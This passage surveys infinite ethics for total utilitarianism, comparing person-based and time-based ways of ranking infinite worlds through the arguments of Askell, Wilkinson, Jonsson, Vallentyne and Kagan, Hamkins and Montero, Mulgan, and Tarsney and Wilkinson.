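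So the person-by-person comparison is safe only when the same people exist either way. This is a severe restriction, because over an endless future nearly everything we do affects who will be born. Helping someone across a road can delay a few drivers by a few minutes, which can change which child a couple conceives that night. That child's life will affect the timing of other conceptions, and eventually the two futures may have nobody in common.

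### Every second person or every fifth

Askell shows that the person-centred approach often gives no answer even when the populations are the same. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, adapts the argument to an endless line of people. We must let either every second person or every fifth person be killed, and the survivors will have equally pleasant lives. Almost everyone would say that letting every second person die is worse.

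We can set aside the people whose fate is the same either way. The rest form two infinite groups. Those in group A, at places 5, 15, 25, …, live only if every second person dies. Those in group B, at places 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, …, live only if every fifth person dies.

Now imagine a new line-up in which these people have changed places. Group B and person 5 together fill places 5, 15, 25, …, and the rest of group A fills places 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, …. There is exactly enough room, because all these sets can be paired off with one another. The survivors from the two groups are:

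| | Every second person dies | Every fifth person dies |
|---|---|---|
| Original line-up | A | B |
| New line-up | B and person 5 | A without person 5 |

The Pareto principle, applied to people, implies that "B and person 5" is better than "B", since one more person lives and nobody else is affected. For the same reason, "A" is better than "A without person 5".

Suppose that in the original line-up it is at least as good for every fifth person to die as for every second, so that B is at least as good as A. A is better than "A without person 5". The new line-up looks the same except for who stands where, so "A without person 5" must be at least as good as "B and person 5", which is better than B. So B would be better than itself, which is impossible.

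Moving one member of group B in with group A, instead of the reverse, rules out the opposite ranking in the same way. Neither outcome is at least as good as the other, so the two are incomparable rather than equally good.

The argument relies on four assumptions:

1. The Pareto principle holds for people.
2. If one outcome is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.
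3. A ranking does not depend on which particular individuals occupy which roles.
4. People could have occupied each other's places.

Askell proves similar results for worlds whose populations overlap only partly or not at all, and concludes that most pairs of infinite worlds are incomparable. She recognises that this conclusion creates serious puzzles about which acts are permissible, but thinks giving up any of the four assumptions would be worse.

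### Wilkinson's case for times and places

Wilkinson rejects the Pareto principle for people. He expects a theory to rank the outcomes of choices that people will really face, though not every conceivable pair of worlds. If our acts benefit infinitely many future people and harm infinitely many others, the person-centred approach will hardly ever rank those outcomes. He therefore takes positions in space and time as the locations of value. He adds up the utility within an ever larger region around some starting point and counts one world as better if its total eventually stays higher, whatever the starting point. On this view it is worse to let every second person die than every fifth, because the deaths are closer together along the line.

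Wilkinson accepts that his approach has a drawback. In one example, infinitely many people stand in a line to dance, and each person's enjoyment depends on the dance and on her place in the line. One dance gives the places utilities of 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and another gives them 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, …. But the dancers stand in a different order in the second dance, so each enjoys it exactly as much as the first. On Wilkinson's view, the first dance is better even though it is better for nobody. The sphere of suffering is a similar case whose verdict is harder to accept. He thinks we should accept counterintuitive verdicts in such cases because the alternative is to have no verdict in ordinary life.

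This defence is weakened because, as Wilkinson shows, the simple version of his rule for counting by position does not always give an answer in ordinary life. Suppose a family that celebrates Christmas every year for ever moves house, which shifts an endless series of happy days a short distance. Depending on where the count starts, the growing region may keep reaching each year's celebration at the old house just before the one at the new house. The running total of the difference between the two outcomes then never settles at zero or on one side of it, so the rule cannot rank them, even if the family moves by only a millimetre. The rule also fails when an act has endless random effects, as in the coin-toss case that is a problem for PMU*. Wilkinson strengthens the rule to deal with these problems, so his argument against the person-centred approach depends on the stronger version.

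His view also agrees with the Pareto principle for people if only finitely many of them are in different positions in the two worlds.

### The person born at time *t*

Jonsson looks for a middle way between adding up by time and adding up by person. The proposal compares the lifetime utility of whoever is born at a given time in one future with that of whoever is born at the same time in the other. "The person born in 2300" can refer to a particular individual, who might have been born at some other time, but Jonsson uses it to mean whoever is born in 2300, as "the winner of the next election" can mean whoever wins.

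He defends this with Parfit's No-Difference View, which holds that it doesn't matter morally whether a choice affects the same future people or changes which people will exist. If the policies didn't change who was born in 2300, we would compare the same person's life under each policy. By the No-Difference View, we can reason the same way when the policies lead to different people.

Suppose one person lives at a time and we can either conserve a natural resource or use it up. Conservation gives successive people lifetime utilities of 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, …, and depletion gives 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, …. The two futures have nobody in common, so the Pareto principle for people does not apply. Even if we count people who never exist as having zero utility, infinitely many people gain from conservation (those who exist only under it) and infinitely many lose (those who exist only under depletion). The sum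 of the differences can therefore rise or fall without limit, depending on the order of counting. But if we match people by when they are born, everyone after the second person has a lower utility under depletion than their counterpart has under conservation.

Jonsson's method also avoids Cain's objection, at least in Ordeal. Each life there is good on balance, so whoever is born at any given time is better off than in a world where everyone has zero utility. Times of birth are ordered, even though people are not, so Jonsson can use running totals of lifetime utility. He can therefore rank lives worth 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, … above lives worth 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, …, a pair that Askell regards as incomparable when the people differ.

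The frozen embryos bring back the conflict with the Pareto principle for people. Suppose an island has room for one person at a time, and living conditions alternate so that successive lives are worth 1, 2, 1, 2, …. By thawing the embryos in a different order, we can give the first person a life worth 2 and leave everyone else as well off as before. We move her to the second period, the second person to the fourth, the fourth to the sixth, and so on, and fill the odd-numbered periods with the remaining people. This is an improvement by the Pareto principle for people, but Jonsson's method ranks the two orders equally, because the life in each period is worth the same as before.

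Jonsson thinks this example counts against the person-centred approach. Its defenders object to theories on which order matters, but here they have to care about the order of thawing. The charge seems too strong. They care about the order only because it gives a particular person a better life, and the first person could reasonably complain if we told her that the change made no difference.

Jonsson's method also has a more practical difficulty, because it matches people one to one by time of birth. He grants that it would need a looser notion of "the person born at time *t*" if people were born a second earlier in one future, or if two were born in each period. Real choices also change how many people are born, and matching by birth time does not provide a way to compare a generation of a billion people with a generation of ten.

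## Vallentyne and Kagan's general theory, and Mulgan's case for bypassing the debate

Running totals work for times because times come in order. People come in no particular order, yet Vallentyne had conceded in 1995 that the person-centred approach is closer to the spirit of utilitarianism. In *Infinite Value and Finitely Additive Value Theory* (1997), he and the moral philosopher Shelly Kagan set out a more general theory that allows the locations of value to be people, times or anything else. In the bibliography of his Routledge encyclopedia entry, Vallentyne calls it an "abstract generalization" of the core idea of his 1993 paper.

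The theory is for anyone who ranks worlds with finitely many locations by adding up the value at each. Total utilitarians add up well-being, but the theory also covers someone who adds up beauty or knowledge.

### The Basic Idea

Vallentyne and Kagan start from a principle they call the Basic Idea. Suppose two worlds have exactly the same locations. If the first is better than the second relative to every finite set of those locations, then the first is better overall. A single location is a finite set, so for a utilitarian the condition holds only when every location has more value in the first world. Lauwers and Vallentyne note that this makes the weak Pareto principle a special case of the Basic Idea.

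The Basic Idea gives no ranking if even one location loses. Suppose an act takes one unit from one person and gives a unit to each of infinitely many others. The act makes things worse relative to the set containing only the loser, so the condition fails. Vallentyne and Kagan therefore strengthened the principle. Under the new version, SBI1, the first world is better if we can expand any finite set of shared locations, by adding finitely many more, until the first world stays ahead by at least some fixed amount whichever locations we add next.

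Vallentyne introduced PMU* with the example of 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, … against 3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, …. If the numbers are instead the lifetime utilities of the same people in two worlds, four people have two units less in the first world and everyone else has one unit more. Any finite group can be enlarged to include those four and at least nine of the others. For the enlarged group, the first world's total is at least 9 − 8 = 1 unit higher, and adding anyone else increases its lead. SBI1 therefore gives the same answer as PMU*, but without putting the people in order.

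The fixed amount matters when the lead shrinks. PMU* ranks 1, 0, 0, 0, … above 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, although both sum to 1. SBI1 does not, because the first sequence's lead falls below any fixed amount as the group grows.

Lauwers and Vallentyne later proved that SBI1 is equivalent to a much simpler rule. The first world is better than the second if the total gain, summed over the locations that have more value in the first, exceeds the total loss, summed over the locations that have less. Infinite gains exceed any finite loss, but the rule gives no ranking if gains and losses are both infinite. Lauwers and Vallentyne recommend using this version and forgetting the "complex and arcane language" of SBI1.

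### What an order adds

The earlier pair 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, … and 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, … involves both infinite gains and infinite losses, since the differences are +1, +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, …. If the locations are people, we can enlarge any finite group by adding enough people who are better off in the first world to put that world ahead, or enough who are worse off in it to put it behind. SBI1 therefore ranks neither world above the other.

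If the locations are times, we can consider only unbroken stretches of time. Every stretch of five or more periods has a total difference of at least +1, wherever it begins, so the first world is better. This method also works if time has no beginning, and so no first period from which to start a running total.

The Basic Idea and SBI1 both require the two worlds to have the same locations. Jonsson points out that Vallentyne and Kagan have separate principles for locations with a natural order, but these don't help someone who adds up value by person. So the person-centred version of the theory gives no ranking if everyone in one world has two units of value, everyone in another has one, and the worlds have nobody in common.

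Vallentyne and Kagan's most general principle states only sufficient conditions for one world to be better than another, and they wrote that they "would be very surprised if it cannot be strengthened". Hamkins and Montero quote this remark in *Utilitarianism in Infinite Worlds* (2000), but argue that the principle is already too strong, because it conflicts with the idea that adding utility makes a world better.

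### The infinite soccer team

Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero went further in *With infinite utility, more needn't be better* (2000) and attacked the weak Pareto principle itself. They imagine a soccer team with one player for every integer. Player *k* has talent *k*, and a trainer offers to raise every player's talent by one unit.

| Player | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
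| Talent before training | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
| Talent after training | … | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |

Every player has improved, so by weak Pareto the team is better. But the team had exactly one player at each level of talent both before and after the training. Hamkins and Montero conclude that the training was a waste of time. They hold that two worlds are equally good if they have the same pattern of value, regardless of which locations have which values.

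Where locations have an order, they require the pattern to keep that order, which makes their principle more modest than unrestricted anonymity. A defender of running totals can object that Van Liedekerke's rearrangement changes the order of the times. The soccer example keeps the order, because the whole row of talents moves one place along. If the numbers were utilities in successive years, with no first or last year, adding one unit to every year would produce the same history as starting everything a year earlier.

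Lauwers and Vallentyne adopt the answer that Mulgan gives in *Transcending the infinite utility debate* (2002). We first have to decide whether the locations of value are the players or the positions on the field. Suppose each player improves by one unit and then takes over the position of the player who used to be one unit better. Every position then has the same talent as before, and Lauwers and Vallentyne agree that the team has not improved. If Weak Pareto applies to positions, as it plausibly should when we are judging a soccer team, it does not imply that the team has improved.

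This deals with only one version of the example. If the players improve and stay where they are, there is more talent at every position, and weak Pareto still conflicts with the claim that only the pattern matters.

The analogy also helps Hamkins and Montero less in ethics. A coach values a player's talent for what it does for the team, so it is natural to look at positions, but utilitarians do not usually value people's happiness for what it does for some larger pattern. If infinitely many people each become happier, it is hard to see why nothing should count as having improved because somebody else used to be that happy.

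### Why more at every location should be better

Lauwers and Vallentyne do not rest their case on this intuition. They begin with two principles that Hamkins and Montero accept. One is that if two worlds both have finite totals, the world with the greater total is better. The other is that a world is at least as good as another if every location has at least as much value in it. Now consider a team of beginners:

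| Position | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |
| One player trained | … | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … |
| Everyone trained | … | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

Training one player is an improvement, because the total rises from 0 to 1. Training the rest cannot make the team worse, because no position loses anything. So a team in which everyone has one unit is better than one in which everyone has none.

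To extend this result to the original team, they add the assumption described earlier, that a ranking depends only on the differences between two worlds at each location. Training raises the original team's talent by one unit at every position, which is also the difference between the beginners and the fully trained team. So the original team must be better after training too.

Hamkins and Montero have to reject the added assumption. Lauwers and Vallentyne show why this is important by asking whether it matters where we put the zero on each location's scale. If only differences matter, we can choose each zero separately. If we set the zero for player *k*'s talent at *k*, every player scores 0 before training and 1 after it, so the pattern has changed. It seemed unchanged only because we compared one player's level with another's.

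Hamkins and Montero can reply that such comparisons are meaningful. In *Utilitarianism in Infinite Worlds* they assume that zero means the same thing at every location, and they note that Vallentyne and Kagan assume this too. But being able to compare levels does not show that the comparison should affect the ranking. For a utilitarian, it never does in finite cases. The claim about patterns has the odd result that a benefit to everyone may improve nothing, and giving up that claim seems more plausible than denying that comparisons of levels are also irrelevant to the ranking in infinite cases.

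### When gains and losses are both infinite

The argument does not help with worlds such as 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 1, 1, 1, 1, …, where infinitely many locations gain and infinitely many lose. Lauwers and Vallentyne think such worlds are incomparable if the locations have no order, and they support this with a further principle. Suppose we take value from a location above zero and give it to one below zero, without pushing either past zero. They propose that if one world is better than another, it should still be better after any number of these transfers.

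Now suppose that a world with values of +1, −1, +1, −1, … were better than one with zero everywhere. Transfers could cancel every +1 using only every second −1, because both collections are infinite. This would leave infinitely many −1s and no +1s, which is clearly worse than zero everywhere, so the original world cannot be better. Reversing the signs shows that it cannot be worse either. Nor can it be equally good, since adding half a unit would then make it better, and the same transfers would bring back the contradiction.

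The proposed principle is open to doubt because it permits infinitely many transfers at once, and Lauwers and Vallentyne say only that they find it plausible. But if they are right, a utilitarian who adds up value by person cannot settle these cases with a better rule.

### Mulgan's case for a bypass

Mulgan accepts that an infinite future threatens to paralyse utilitarianism, and that utilitarians need a principled way to tell which infinite futures are better. After examining Vallentyne and Kagan's proposal, he concludes that it is best to bypass the debate.

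Mulgan's case depends on two ideas. The first is that of an ultimate location, a term Jonsson traces to Vallentyne and Kagan. The same value can occur in a person's life, at a time and in a place, and the ultimate locations are the ones a theory should use when its verdict depends on which of these it chooses. The second is the philosopher Derek Parfit's No-Difference View, which holds that it does not matter whether a choice changes who will exist. Jonsson also relies on this view, and Mulgan observes that most utilitarian accounts of our obligations to future people share it.

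The following steps are a reconstruction of how these ideas lead to his conclusion, based on his own summary and on what Jonsson and Lauwers and Vallentyne report:

1. Utilitarians need to rank infinite futures.
2. Vallentyne and Kagan's principles can rank them only if their ultimate locations are the same or have a natural order.
3. If people are the ultimate locations, they have no natural order, and almost any choice eventually changes who exists.
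4. So the principles rank many futures when the people are the same but fail to rank similar futures when the people differ.
5. By the No-Difference View, this change in who exists should not matter.
6. So utilitarians need another way of thinking about the future.

Jonsson's depletion case illustrates steps 4 and 5. If the same people would exist either way, SBI1 ranks conservation (2, 2, 2, 2, …) above depletion (3, 3, 1, 1, …), because depletion gains only two units and loses infinitely many. If the choice also changes who is born, SBI1 does not rank the two, though a believer in the No-Difference View would expect the same ranking as before.

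Step 6 is the weakest. Jonsson starts from the same view and concludes that the theory needs different locations, so he compares whoever is born at each time. He also restricts the No-Difference View to choices that would have involved the same people if the choice had not affected anyone's identity. The view therefore does not apply to Vallentyne's world of clones, which has extra people for every original person.

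But the No-Difference View does not tell us which person in one future corresponds to which in the other. Suppose two futures have nobody in common, and each contains infinitely many people with one unit and infinitely many with two. We could pair people who are equally well off, which makes the futures equal. We could also pair infinitely many people who have two units in the first future with people who have one in the second, and still pair everyone else equally. Then the first future looks better for infinitely many people and worse for none. Pairing them the other way makes the second look better. Utilitarians can ignore the choice of pairing when the populations are finite and the same size, because every pairing gives the same total difference. They cannot ignore it when the populations are infinite, and Mulgan might have wanted to avoid this problem.

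### Can utilitarians leave the unaffected part out?

One way to bypass the debate is to keep reasoning as utilitarians do in finite cases and consider only what our acts will change. Tarsney and Wilkinson give the best defence of this approach in their work on longtermism, the view that the value of our acts depends mainly on their effects on the far future. Their principle, Sum of Differences, is to subtract one world's value from the other's at each location and add up the results. Locations where the two worlds have equal value add nothing to the sum, even if there are infinitely many of them. If one world has values of 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, … and the other 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …, the differences are −1, +1, +1, 0, 0, …, and the first world is better by one unit.

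Vallentyne and Kagan assign a value of zero to a location that does not exist, so the two worlds being compared need not have the same locations. An act that creates one happy person and affects nobody else is an improvement even if infinitely many people exist already.

Leaving out the unaffected part lets the utilitarian bypass the debate in practice by doing ordinary sums, but the principle behind it comes from the debate itself. Tarsney and Wilkinson credit it to Vallentyne and Kagan and to Lauwers and Vallentyne, among others. Not everyone can accept this principle. If there are infinitely many people at every whole-number level of happiness and we raise one person from 3 to 4, there are still infinitely many people at every level. Anyone who thinks that only the number of people at each level matters must conclude that we have not improved the world. A utilitarian has to reject this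 view to justify leaving out the unaffected part.

Another obstacle is that we may affect more than we can predict. On some cosmological theories, random fluctuations will go on producing conscious brains for ever, long after the stars have burned out. Our acts might alter which brains appear and what they experience. Tarsney and Wilkinson reply that we have no evidence about how any particular act would alter them, so each possible experience at each place and time has the same probability whatever we do. When they extend Sum of Differences to probabilities, the distant brains therefore don't affect the comparison between acts either.

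This reply works less well for Garcia and Nelson's parents, who must decide whether to have a child this year or next. Suppose their family will never die out and, as many philosophers believe, nobody could have had different parents. Then each child would have infinitely many possible descendants who have no chance of existing if the parents have the other child instead. If people are the locations, each option raises the prospects of infinitely many possible people and lowers those of infinitely many others. Sum of Differences then gives no answer, even if the parents have no idea which family would be happier. If times and places are the locations, the two options may look the same after a few generations, and the problem disappears. So the parents cannot bypass the question of ultimate locations, which is where Mulgan's own analysis began.

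An endless family is unlikely. Tarsney and Wilkinson think there is substantial evidence that we can affect only a finite part of the universe, because our effects can't spread faster than light and because life as we know it will end as the universe runs down. But they give some probability to theories on which our descendants could create new universes with infinitely many inhabitants. Raising the chance that humanity survives would then raise the chance of an infinite future population.

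If everyone in that population would have a good life, their principle still counts raising the probability from 50% to 51% as an infinite improvement. The principle gives no answer if infinitely many lives would be good and infinitely many bad, as in 1, −1, 1, −1, …. It also doesn't rank a small increase in the chance that future people have utilities of 2, 6, 2, 6, … instead of 3, 4, 3, 4, …. Someone trying to improve humanity's prospects over the very long run cannot ignore such cases, although a parent or a politician deciding something with no foreseeable effect on the distant future usually can.

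### Changing the question

A more thorough way to bypass the debate would be to stop judging acts by comparing whole futures. Mulgan defends a utilitarianism whose central question is what moral code we should teach the next generation in *How should utilitarians think about the future?* (2017). This theory is a good test of whether changing the question helps, though it does not show what he had in mind in 2002.

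It does help with identity, because we can ask which code to teach the next generation without knowing who will belong to it. But a utilitarian presumably prefers one code to another because of its results. If teaching one code would lead to two units of utility a year for ever, and teaching another would lead to one, the utilitarian has to compare the same two futures that started the debate. Judging codes only by their effects over the next century would avoid the comparison, but a utilitarian would need a reason for stopping there.

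The difficulty also remains when we move from outcomes to gambles. In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) show that two attractive principles conflict when there may be infinitely many people. The first is that what is better for everyone is better overall, and the second is that an option certain to turn out better is the better option. The conflict also affects many alternatives to utilitarianism and many ways of dealing with risk other than maximising expected value.

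Utilitarians could instead give later happiness less weight, so that an endless future has a finite total. As Tarsney and Wilkinson point out, this gives up impartiality between times, and it doesn't help if infinitely many people are alive at once in an infinite space. They also consider ignoring very small probabilities, which would exclude the far-fetched theories on which we can foreseeably affect infinitely many people. Together with Sum of Differences, this would come closest to what Mulgan recommended, since it would let utilitarians make nearly all their decisions with finite sums. But utilitarians would have to decide how small a probability must be before they may ignore it. Tarsney and Wilkinson think this policy has worse drawbacks than extending total utilitarianism to infinite worlds.
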